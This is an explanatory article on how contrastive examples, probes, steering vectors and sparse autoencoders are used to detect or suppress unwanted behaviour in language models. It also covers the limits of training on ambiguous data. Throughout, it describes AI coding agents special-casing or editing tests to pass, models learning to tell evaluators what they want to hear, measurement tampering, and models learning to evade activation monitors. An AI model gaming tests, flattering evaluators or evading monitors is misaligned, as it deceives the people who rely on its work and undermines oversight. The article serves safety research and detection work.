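# Using contrastive examples and feature selection to separate intended from unwanted behaviour in learned models

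## What are contrastive examples, and what is compared inside the model?

A contrastive example is an example on which two behaviours that usually look alike give different results. Researchers use such examples, mostly in pairs, to search the numbers a trained language model computes internally for those that differ between the intended behaviour and an unwanted one. There are thousands of candidates, and picking out the few that matter is called feature selection. Developers can use the selected features to detect the unwanted behaviour, change it while the model runs, or train it away.

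### Two patches that pass the same tests

Suppose a developer asks two AI coding assistants to fix a function that should report whether a year is a leap year. The function returns True for every year divisible by four, so it gets 1900 wrong (a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400). The test suite checks the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. One assistant adds the missing century rule. The other adds a line that returns False if the year is 1900. Both patches pass all four tests, so the developer can't tell them apart from the test results alone. But for the year 2100, the function with the century rule correctly returns False, while the one with the special case for 1900 returns True.

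Repairing the function is the intended behaviour, meaning what the developers want the model to do. Special-casing the tests is the unwanted behaviour, which looks the same as the intended behaviour on most or all of the examples the developers checked.

Real coding models also special-case tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) lists this among the ways models pass tests without solving the task, along with editing the test files and redefining the equality operator so that every comparison returns true. According to the paper, standard benchmarks typically cannot tell such shortcuts from genuine solutions, so *ImpossibleBench* alters tests so that a correct program must fail them. In its simplest example, the task is to write a primality check and the altered test asserts that 7 is not prime, so any program that passes has taken a shortcut. *EvilGenie* (2025), another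 benchmark for coding agents, instead withholds a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and does not tell the agent that they exist. The year 2100 would be a good hidden test of this kind.

Checks of this kind examine the finished code, and somebody has to think of the right input first. The alternative is to look inside the model while it writes the patch. For this comparison, the two assistants should be the same model run twice. A single model can produce either patch because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Two separately trained networks would be much harder to compare, because the same position in their internal lists of numbers can have an entirely different role in each network.

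### Layers, tokens and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3, a family of openly available models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and averages 3.94 characters per token in English. The model converts each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer typically has two parts. An attention block moves information between token positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector already at that position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for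 finding causes of behaviour inside networks, credits this view of transformers to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers, and each activation consists of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. Comparing two runs requires first choosing a layer and a position. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the difference between a test and real use, takes the final token of the prompt by default. Averaging over all the tokens of a sentence or passage is another common choice.

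### What subtraction removes

Take a toy model whose activations have three numbers instead of 4,096. Give it the leap-year task with two different last sentences. In one version the assistant announces that it will return False for 1900, and in the other that it will add the century rule. Everything before that sentence is identical. Suppose the activations at the end of the two texts are (7, 2, 5) for special-casing and (4, 2, 1) for repair. Both texts contain the same function, the same failing test and the same instructions, and much of each activation reflects that common content. Subtraction removes it:

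$$(7, 2, 5) - (4, 2, 1) = (3, 0, 4).$$

A second pair, about a function that parses prices, has activations (4, 9, 6) for special-casing and (1, 9, 2) for repair. The second number is very different from the one in the first pair because the task is different, but subtracting again gives (3, 0, 4).

The algebra is short. If an activation is the sum of a part $c$ that comes from the shared content and a part $b$ that comes from the behaviour, then

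$$(c + b_{\text{special}}) - (c + b_{\text{repair}}) = b_{\text{special}} - b_{\text{repair}},$$

and $c$ drops out, whatever it is. It drops out only if both texts share it. Subtracting the price repair from the leap-year special case gives (7, 2, 5) − (1, 9, 2) = (6, −7, 3), where the largest entry records the change of task and has nothing to do with cheating. For this reason a contrastive example usually comes with a near-identical counterpart.

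*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. Real coding transcripts do not come in such closely matched pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studies essentially the leap-year case at full scale, with tests that no honest solution can pass. It contrasts passages in which a model games the tests with passages in which it declines to, and measures each kind of passage against the rest of the same transcript.

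Real activations follow the toy algebra only roughly. Layers are not linear, so the shared content does not contribute exactly the same vector to both texts, and the differences vary from pair to pair. Researchers therefore average the differences over many pairs. Averaging does not remove a confound, which is a property other than the behaviour of interest, such as length or topic, that consistently differs between the two classes.

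### Directions, probes and steering

The difference (3, 0, 4) is useful mainly as a direction, that is, for where it points and not for how long it is. Its length is $\sqrt{9 + 0 + 16} = 5$, and dividing by 5 gives the unit vector $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The projection of an activation $h$ onto $v$ is a single number,

$$p = v \cdot h = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2 + v_3 h_3,$$

which measures how far $h$ extends along $v$. For the four toy activations it comes out as follows.

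| Text | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Leap years, special-casing | (7, 2, 5) | 8.2 |
| Leap years, repair | (4, 2, 1) | 3.2 |
| Prices, special-casing | (4, 9, 6) | 7.2 |
| Prices, repair | (1, 9, 2) | 2.2 |

A threshold of 5 sorts all four activations correctly, but the direction came from these same four, so a fair test would need new ones.

A linear probe does the same job in a slightly more general form. It is a simple classifier that learns from activations with known labels, and for two classes it typically computes

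$$P(\text{special-casing}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where the weights $w$ form a direction and $b$ shifts the cut. With $w = v$ and $b = -5$, the leap-year activations get probabilities of 0.96 and 0.14. Normally $w$ and $b$ come from an optimisation that fits the labels as well as possible, and the resulting $w$ need not point the same way as the average difference. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network: they take readings and leave the network as it was.

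Steering does alter the computation. It adds a direction to the model's activations while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + s\,v.$$

The number $s$ sets the strength. With $s = -5$ the special-casing activation (7, 2, 5) becomes (4, 2, 1), which is exactly the activation for repair, and the remaining layers carry on from there. (Whether a real model would then write a real repair is an empirical matter.) The same addition applied to an activation that was already fine moves (4, 2, 1) to (1, 2, −3), where none of the examples lie. Meek and colleagues reduce this side effect with activation capping, a method they take from earlier work:

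$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\, p - \tau)\,v.$$

Here $\tau$ is a ceiling on the projection. If $\tau = 4$, the special-casing activation drops from 8.2 to 4, and the repair activation stays at 3.2.

### Neurons, directions and SAE features as candidates

Here, a feature is one measurable quantity in the representation. The simplest candidate is a neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation vector. A researcher can go through all 4,096 neurons one by one, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many coordinates, which works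 because only a few concepts are active at a time.

Directions are more flexible than single coordinates because they measure a weighted sum of coordinates, $d = \alpha a_i + \beta a_j + \dots + b$, where the weights can be anything. There are infinitely many directions, so the researcher needs a way to find a good one. Probes and averaged differences find directions using labelled examples.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, produces a finite list of directions without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a much larger learned set. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write the two steps as

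$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder, which turns the model's activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, into a longer vector $a$ with one entry for each SAE feature. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and together with a penalty during training it keeps most entries at zero. The second equation is the decoder, which multiplies each nonzero entry by the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards the original $x$. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a one-layer transformer. It decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's short summary of the same title.

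In the toy model, suppose that the decoder bias is zero and that two of the SAE's features matter. One has the column (4, 2, 1) and is active on code that handles dates. The other has the column (0.6, 0, 0.8). The decoder rebuilds the special-casing activation as

$$1 \cdot (4, 2, 1) + 5 \cdot (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (7, 2, 5),$$

and for the repair activation it needs only the date feature. The whole difference between the two behaviours then sits in one entry of $a$, which is 5 in one case and 0 in the other. A real SAE may well spread it over several entries.

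Neurons, directions and SAE features each turn an activation into one number. A neuron's value is the activation's projection onto a direction with a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. An SAE feature's value is also a weighted sum, with a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ as the weights, followed by a bias and the function $\sigma$. So a researcher can compare any of these values between special-casing and repair in the same way, and rank the candidates by how well they separate the two.

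Each of them also supplies a direction to steer along: the neuron's own axis, the direction itself, or the SAE feature's decoder column. To steer with feature $i$, Arad and colleagues encode the activation, raise $a_i$ by $s$ times $a_{\max}$, the largest entry of $a$, and decode. The result is $\hat{x} + s\,a_{\max}\,d_i$, where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the original activation and $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. This differs from ordinary steering only in that the vector is added to the reconstruction instead of the original activation, so whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct is lost.

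All of this assumes that the behaviour corresponds to something close to a straight line in activation space. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence that language models represent features as linear directions. However, Mueller and colleagues mention that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

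### Where the approach came from

Researchers treated differences in meaning as directions before large language models existed. In 2013, they were solving analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors. Probing classifiers came into use in the mid-2010s and became a standard tool for testing what information a layer contains. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which uses the comparison to intervene in the model. They subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while the model processed another text. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs instead of one in contrastive activation addition, which they released in December 2023 and published at a conference in 2024.

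### Detecting, changing and training

A developer who has found a direction for special-casing can use it for detection. Monitoring software computes the projection onto this direction while the assistant works and raises an alarm when it gets too high, without changing the patch. This works as long as the projection rises whenever the model special-cases, even if the direction doesn't help cause the special-casing.

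Changing the behaviour at run time (steering) requires more than monitoring it, because pushing along a direction that merely accompanies special-casing may do nothing useful. Steering does not change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the developer can vary its strength or switch it off. Researchers often use the same direction for monitoring and steering. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* builds one from 16 pairs of prompts, uses the unit vector as a probe and rescales the unnormalised difference for steering. Meek and colleagues also monitor and steer with a single direction.

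Training changes the model's weights, and the changes remain afterwards. The developer can train directly on the contrastive examples, using the repair as the answer to imitate. Panickssery and colleagues did the equivalent with their multiple-choice pairs, as a comparison for steering. This takes more computation than building a steering vector from pairs, because training has to send error signals back through the network, while building the vector only requires running the model forwards. A developer could also add the detector's output to the training objective, penalising the model whenever the projection is high. Meek and colleagues avoid this because a capable model trained this way can learn to produce activations that no longer trigger the detector, and may still special-case the tests.

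## Why can training data fail to tell the intended behaviour from the unwanted one?

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers lie from the answers its developers supplied. With $n$ training examples the loss is usually an average,

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the supplied answer and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch. The rule $f$ enters this formula only through its answers on the $n$ inputs. If another rule $g$ gives the same answers on all of them, then $L(f) = L(g)$, whatever the penalty. This is underdetermination: the examples fit more than one rule and give no reason to prefer either.

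More examples of the same kind don't help. Suppose the developer of the leap-year function extends the test suite to every year from 1901 to 2099. The patch with the century rule and the patch with the special case for 1900 both pass all 199 tests, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is a leap year. Holding back some of these years as a validation set doesn't help either, because the patches agree on those too.

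The same thing happens with data that nobody designed to be ambiguous. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, mention a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain to treat it. A classifier can score well by detecting the drain, but then do worse on patients who haven't been treated yet, who are the ones a doctor would want it for.

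### A cow in the desert

Lee and colleagues explain their method with a simpler case, in which the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background would both label every photograph correctly. A single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert is enough to rule out the one that uses the background.

Their method has two stages. The first trains one network with several output heads, which are separate classifiers on top of shared layers. Every head has to fit the labelled photographs. The network also receives unlabelled photographs from the setting where the classifier will be used, and there the animals and backgrounds occur in other combinations. On these, training penalises the mutual information between the predictions $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ of each pair of heads:

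$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = \sum_{\hat y_1, \hat y_2} p(\hat y_1, \hat y_2)\,\log \frac{p(\hat y_1, \hat y_2)}{p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)}.$$

With four unlabelled photographs, one for each combination of cow or camel with grass or sand, an animal head and a background head produce each of the four possible pairs of answers once. Each pair has a joint probability of 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so the mutual information between the heads is zero. Two identical heads produce only two of the pairs, each with probability 1/2, so their mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. The mutual information is also 0.69 between the animal head and a head that always contradicts it. The method doesn't simply reward disagreement, because the contradicting head disagrees on every photograph but still relies on the animal. A further term keeps any head from giving all the unlabelled photographs the same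 label.

The second stage picks a head. The method ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads' predictions differ, a person labels the top few, and the method keeps the head that is most accurate on them. Alternatively, a person can look at which region of an image each head relies on and choose without new labels.

Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photographs they had altered so that waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. They scored each classifier on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. Their method reached 82.4%. Two networks trained independently in the ordinary way reached 34.8% together, and using extra labels to pick the better one raised this only to 36.0%. With 4 labels from the new setting, the method also beat two alternatives that used 128. On tumour images from a hospital that did not appear in the labelled data,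 it scored 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best competitor. On a standard set of celebrity faces, it reached only 55.0% on the worst group. One older method reached 81.1% there when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% without them.

These methods all need unlabelled examples where the misleading correlation doesn't hold, and someone who can label a few of them. Labelling is easy for a picture of a cow in a desert, but harder for code with a subtle bug.

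### When the evaluator can be wrong

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report honestly on facts that its developers cannot check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it informally in 2021. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the problem mathematically and prove that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution.

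In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts. Let $Y$ be the truth about a piece of code, $E$ the engineer's verdict and $D$ the model's answer. The reward can depend on $E$ but not directly on $Y$, because nobody observes $Y$. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. An honest model gives the answer most likely to be true according to its own model of the world, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer the engineer would most likely give. The two could compare as follows on the leap-year function.

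| Patch | Correct? | Engineer's verdict | Honest model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Century rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No change | No | No | No | No |
| Visible special case for 1900 | No | No | No | No |
| Special case hidden in a library | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If training contains only patches like the first three, both models earn full reward.

Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of situations (formally, probability distributions) available for training. The environment is ambiguous between two objectives $U$ and $\tilde U$ if, in every situation in $\mathcal{S}$, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. The objectives diverge substantially if, in some situation, every policy optimal for $\tilde U$ scores far below the best possible on $U$. A model is robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$ if its policy is optimal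 in every situation in $\mathcal{S}$.

Their Lemma 1 concerns any training strategy that may output any robustly capable model. The proof is short:

1. Take a model that is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere, inside and outside $\mathcal{S}$.
2. Because of the ambiguity, its policies within $\mathcal{S}$ are also optimal for $U$, so it counts as robustly capable on the training objective.
3. The strategy may therefore output this model.
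4. Outside $\mathcal{S}$ there is a situation where the model competently pursues $\tilde U$ and does very badly on $U$.

Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training, meaning that the best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from the best guess about the truth. Suppose the engineer approves 80% of patches with a hidden special case, and the model can recognise such patches. Answering "correct" earns 0.8 on average and answering "incorrect" earns 0.2, so every model that is optimal for the reward gives the false answer. The general result is that every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator, for almost all environments that meet some technical conditions, one being that the answer doesn't influence the facts in question. Random mistakes are much less harmful. If the engineer reverses 20% of all verdicts regardless of the patch, the true answer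 still earns 0.8 on average.

Theorem 5.2 removes the mistakes from training by assuming that the engineer is right about everything in $\mathcal{S}$ but wrong about something outside it. The environment is then ambiguous between rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the engineer, which differ on the hidden special case. By Lemma 1, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable models may output either the honest model or the simulator, so the theorem shows only that the honest model is not guaranteed.

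Together, the theorems imply that adding harder training examples can make the problem worse. If the same engineer labels them and makes predictable mistakes, training is certain to produce the simulator, where before it only might have. Examples that distinguish the intended behaviour from the unwanted one help only if their labels are more accurate than the engineer's usual judgements.

### Is real training indifferent?

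Theorem 5.2 depends on the term "indifferent", which Friedl and colleagues apply to a strategy that, for all the developers know, may output either of two models. In their example, a strategy is not indifferent if it doesn't stop until the model clears a capability threshold that only one of the two models clears. Such a threshold would not separate the models in the table above, since both clear any threshold measured on the first three rows.

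Training favours some rules over others even when they fit the data equally well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which networks fit simple functions earlier than complicated ones. The bird experiment also suggests a preference, because two independently trained networks could have learned different rules but did not do so in any useful way. A preference for simple rules helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one, and in the bird photographs it evidently wasn't.

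The intended behaviour might be simpler to learn for a large language model that already represents whether code works, if the engineer's blind spots are complicated by comparison. Harris and colleagues cite some support for this from 2023 work, in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's errors. They did not correct all of them, and an error like rewarding flattery is simple to learn and improves the model's score in training.

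Harris and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the rewards for two competing answers were nearly tied. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether a user's one-digit addition was right. When the sum was wrong, objecting earned 1 and agreeing earned $s$, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that varied from example to example. If $s$ is spread evenly over that range, agreeing also earns 1 on average, so the reward favours neither answer for a model that can't see $s$. Over nine runs, the average false-positive rate (accepting wrong sums) barely changed, from 47.4% before training to 47.9% after.

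When the prompt did describe how easily the evaluator could be swayed, six of nine runs learned to use the description and three stayed sycophantic, though the runs differed only in their random seed. Using the description earned more reward than staying sycophantic, but nobody could have predicted which seeds would learn to do so.

The assumption therefore requires less than it first appears to. Real training favours some models over others, but if nobody can predict which, it still counts as indifferent under the definition. To reject the assumption, developers would have to show that their procedure favours the honest model in particular. I don't think a general tendency towards simplicity would show that.

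### Why looking inside the model is different

Friedl and colleagues formalise a model as a map from situations to policies, without representing its activations. Their theorems are therefore about choosing between models by their answers. Two models can give the same answers on every training example but compute them differently, so a method that inspects activations has information that the theorems leave out, though it may still fail. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution and list feedback from interpretability methods (tools for examining a model's internals) as future work.

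A probe can face the same ambiguity as the model. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, $y$ for whether the code is correct and $e$ for whether the engineer would approve it. On the ordinary training examples, the activation is either (1, 1) or (0, 0). A probe that computes $w_y y + w_e e$ fits these equally well with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). On the hidden special case, where the activation is (0, 1), the three probes give 0, 1 and 0.5. One correctly labelled example of this kind would show which weights are right. Without one, the researcher needs other evidence to tell which direction represents correctness and which represents approval, and a real model might not represent the two separately at all.

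### Detecting tampering without labels for it

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an example where such labels are missing. A diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what the cameras around it will show. Sometimes the model predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond will still be there, and sometimes because someone will have tampered with the cameras. The task is to tell these two cases apart.

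*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets with this structure. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. A detector can be trained on a trusted set of easy examples, where the measurements always match the truth, and on a larger untrusted set, where they sometimes don't and the truth is hidden. It is scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, with ties counted as half, so guessing scores 0.5.

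| Dataset | Measurements | A fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents of a Python "vault" | Code removes the diamond and overwrites the checks |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would find in three checks of a company's profit | An AI in the story forges the bank's website |
| Text properties | Whether an edited text has three properties that a certain condition would add | Other conditions cause similar edits |
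| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 test cases | A wrong function passes every test |

The last dataset is closest to the leap-year case. One of its examples is a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first, and it passes its tests because they only check 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Its trusted set consists of functions with at most four lines.

Roger and colleagues start with a model trained to predict the measurements, then search its activations for information about what really happened. One technique uses measurements that contradict each other. If the object in the vault shines like a diamond but isn't hard enough, something like tampering probably happened and only partly worked. They train a probe to separate these examples from trusted ones, which doesn't require labelling any fake positives, and hope it also responds when the tampering succeeds completely.

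Another technique removes a direction from the activations before the probe is trained. Real and fake positives have the same measurements, so a direction that tracks the measurements can't separate them. The technique takes the average activation of untrusted examples with all measurements positive, subtracts the average of the other untrusted examples, and projects the resulting direction out of every activation. In the two-number toy, let $e$ now stand for the measurements, and suppose there are four real positives at (1, 1) for every fake one at (0, 1), the ratio in the vault dataset. With the negatives at (0, 0), the difference of means is (0.8, 1). Projecting it out leaves one direction, along which real positives score 0.16, negatives 0 and fake positives −0.62. A probe trained on the trusted set, where positives score above negatives, then ranks the fake positives below the real ones.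 Without the projection, it could have relied on $e$ alone and ranked them equally.

Results varied between datasets. On the vault dataset, four techniques beat the simple baselines, but Roger and colleagues write in one place that none of the four came close to a probe trained on the true labels and in another that all of them did. On the stories, the probe for contradictory measurements did best but was still far from perfect. Probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5 there, so what they had learned tended to give the wrong answer on the harder examples. The probe for contradictory measurements also beat the baselines on text properties. On function correctness, no technique improved on the simplest baselines. That dataset was also hard for the underlying models, whose AUROC for predicting individual test results was only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the vault measurements.

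These results are hard to carry over to real systems for two reasons. The researchers produced the tampering themselves, so no model had learned to evade the detectors. They also used the true labels to choose which techniques to present in the main part of the paper, which may make those techniques look better than they are.

One researcher has since shared a trained measurement predictor for the vault dataset. EleutherAI, a research group, tested the same general idea on "quirky" models, which behave differently depending on whether a prompt mentions Alice or Bob. It trained detectors on easy examples, tested them on hard ones, and found that a detector could get a perfect score just by spotting the name. In a later update, EleutherAI reported much worse detection on non-arithmetic tasks with Llama 3.1 8B than with the earlier Mistral 7B, and called the results discouraging. Detection worked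 better when the average activations for Alice and Bob were further apart.

These methods also depend on the trusted set being clean. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures this on an image classifier with a planted trigger. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 and another's fell from 0.997 to 0.878. A different trigger in the trusted set had almost no effect.

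### What a contrastive example adds

A contrastive example gives the intended and unwanted rules different losses, though the difference can be small. With 10,000 ambiguous examples and one desert cow, the animal rule and the background rule differ by one mistake in 10,001. That is enough to choose between two finished classifiers, but much less likely to change what a network learns during training. This fits the result that Lee and colleagues got better results using 4 labels to pick a head than other methods got using 128 for training. Searching a model's activations for a feature also means choosing among existing candidates, so a modest number of contrastive examples may be effective there too.

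As with hidden tests, somebody has to suspect the unwanted rule before they can write such an example. Disagreement between heads can suggest candidate examples, but a person or another reliable source still has to supply the right answer. Comparing activations also works only if the model computes something different in the two cases.

A set of contrastive examples is ambiguous if it contains a confound, even when every label is correct. For example, if every special-casing patch is also shorter than the repair it is paired with, a feature for length fits the labels as well as a feature for special-casing.

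## How should contrastive examples be built so that only the behaviour differs?

Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, for example special-casing minus repair. It has three parts:

$$d_i = b + k + r_i.$$

Here $b$ is what the behaviour contributes on average, $k$ is what confounds contribute on average, and $r_i$ is whatever is particular to pair $i$. The remainder $r_i$ has mean zero, because $b$ and $k$ already contain the averages. Over $n$ pairs, the mean difference is

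$$\bar d = b + k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i.$$

If the remainders are independent and each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term has variance $n\sigma^2/n^2 = \sigma^2/n$ in each coordinate, so its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 2$, this is 1 for 4 pairs and 0.1 for 400 pairs. Adding more pairs does not shrink the confound $k$.

In the toy model, special-casing contributes (3, 0, 4). Suppose the special-casing text is always the longer one and the extra length contributes (0, 5, 0). As more pairs are added, the average difference approaches (3, 5, 4), which has length $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. Special-casing alone and extra length alone each raise the projection onto this direction by 25/7.07, or about 3.5, so a monitor using it would flag a long repair as readily as a short special case.

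Researchers can measure only the sum $b + k$ from the activations, so to separate the two parts they have to control how they build the pairs. No design removes every other difference, because identical texts produce identical activations. The two texts in a pair must therefore differ somewhere, but researchers can choose where.

### The same question with opposite answers

The multiple-choice pairs in contrastive activation addition differ only in the answer letter. If the unwanted answer is always A, the average difference in activations includes the difference between the letters A and B as well as the difference in behaviour.

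Shuffling the options fixes this. If a confound contributes $+k$ in a fraction $q$ of the pairs and $-k$ in the rest, its average contribution is $(2q - 1)k$. This is zero when $q = 0.5$ and $0.2k$ when $q = 0.6$. Shuffling makes a systematic confound part of the random remainder, which shrinks as more pairs are added.

Other differences are harder to remove by shuffling. In the leap-year question, the special case is also the wrong answer, so the direction may represent wrong answers in general. Written-out answers add further differences. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two sides of a contrast often differ in length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format and task framing.

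### Opposite instructions before any answer

Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, puts the difference in the instructions. One text begins "You are honest" and the other "You are dishonest", and both continue with the same question, such as what the capital of France is. Clark reads the activation at the last token of each text, before the model writes anything, and the two activations are about 95% shared. Clark makes 800 such pairs from a template and random sentences, so a person chooses only the two contrasting words and doesn't label any answers.

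Clark defends this design by arguing that the honest version would go on to answer "Paris" and the dishonest one "Berlin", so the small difference between their activations must contain some of the information that decides between the two. The activations are taken before the model writes an answer, so the length and wording of answers can't be confounds. But Clark acknowledges that the model can still attend to earlier tokens while writing, so some of the deciding information may never reach the last token.

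Clark uses the difference within the pairs as a reference axis for training a small modification of the model's weights that can push in either direction. On Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, this modification changed the answers to 29.9% of test questions about honesty, compared with 10.0% for simple prompting. But it also changed the answers to 47.0% of control questions about arithmetic and arbitrary preferences, such as a favourite colour, compared with 13.4% for prompting. The intervention therefore affected much more than honesty, although the cause may be the training rather than the pairs.

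### Opposite instructions over identical text

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, also contrasts instructions but includes an answer, the same one on both sides. The method, contrastive teacher forcing, has three steps:

1. The model answers a user's question under a neutral system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation), always choosing the most likely next token.
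2. The model reads this answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the writer as carefully cautious. A checksum confirms that the answer's tokens are identical.
3. At each layer used, the researcher averages the activations over the answer's tokens and subtracts one average from the other.

The answer is the same on both sides, so its content can't produce the difference. The system prompts still differ in wording and total length, though Nadaf matched the length of the phrases describing the writer. He used 12 pairs of phrases in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) with the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. From each domain he kept a subspace (a small set of directions) instead of a single average.

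A reckless writer may also write in a different style, so Nadaf measured how much of the result was style. He built a second set of contrasts that varied only the style, such as formal against casual, and compared the subspaces. For two single directions, the overlap is the square of the cosine of the angle between them. In the toy model, the contaminated direction (3, 5, 4) and the length direction (0, 1, 0) have an overlap of 25/50, or 0.5. For two sets of eight perpendicular unit vectors, written as the columns of $U$ and $V$, Nadaf uses the average

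$$X = \tfrac{1}{8}\,\lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2,$$

which adds up the squared entries of $U^\top V$ and divides by eight. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The persona subspace had an overlap of 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic, while random subspaces would average about 0.0016. About 82% of the persona subspace therefore lies outside the style subspace, but it still contains some style. Nadaf notes that other prompts for persona or style could have given a different figure.

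### Word clues instead of behaviour

Wang and colleagues build contrasts automatically from lists of clues, as in a word-guessing game. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", one prompt asks the model to guess a word from "money, finance, teller, account" and the other from "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues keep both prompts on the same subject, and the remaining clues point to one word or the other. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generates 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters reduce them to about 130:

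- A fixed set of rules rejects clues that give away the answer, vague clues such as "thing", and lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o checks that the two lists share a subject and match in style and difficulty.
- A probe tests whether the steered model's activations separate the two lists, with a minimum AUROC of 0.70.
- The last filter merges near-duplicates.

The second filter addresses what Wang and colleagues call style mismatch, where one list contains only nouns and the other contains prose definitions, so the vector encodes the format. Removing this filter lowered the steering score from 1.28 to 1.11, on a scale from 0 to 2 scored by GPT-4o. Removing the probe lowered it to 0.84, the largest drop. The probe can't replace the style filter, though, because lists in different formats are also easy to separate.

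Wang and colleagues then tried the method on refusal and sycophancy, with source words chosen by hand. For refusal, they contrasted "refusal" with "comply", "explain" and "roleplay" and averaged the three vectors. They scored the steered answers of Llama 3.1 8B on two kinds of prompt. The first kind should produce the target behaviour, such as refusal of a harmful request. The second kind consists of ordinary requests and reasonable opinions in a similar style, such as "Draft a short resignation letter for me", where refusing or disagreeing would be a mistake.

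| Method | Refusal, harmful requests | Refusal, ordinary requests | Honesty, misleading claims | Disagreement, reasonable opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Multiple-choice pairs | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Word clues | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

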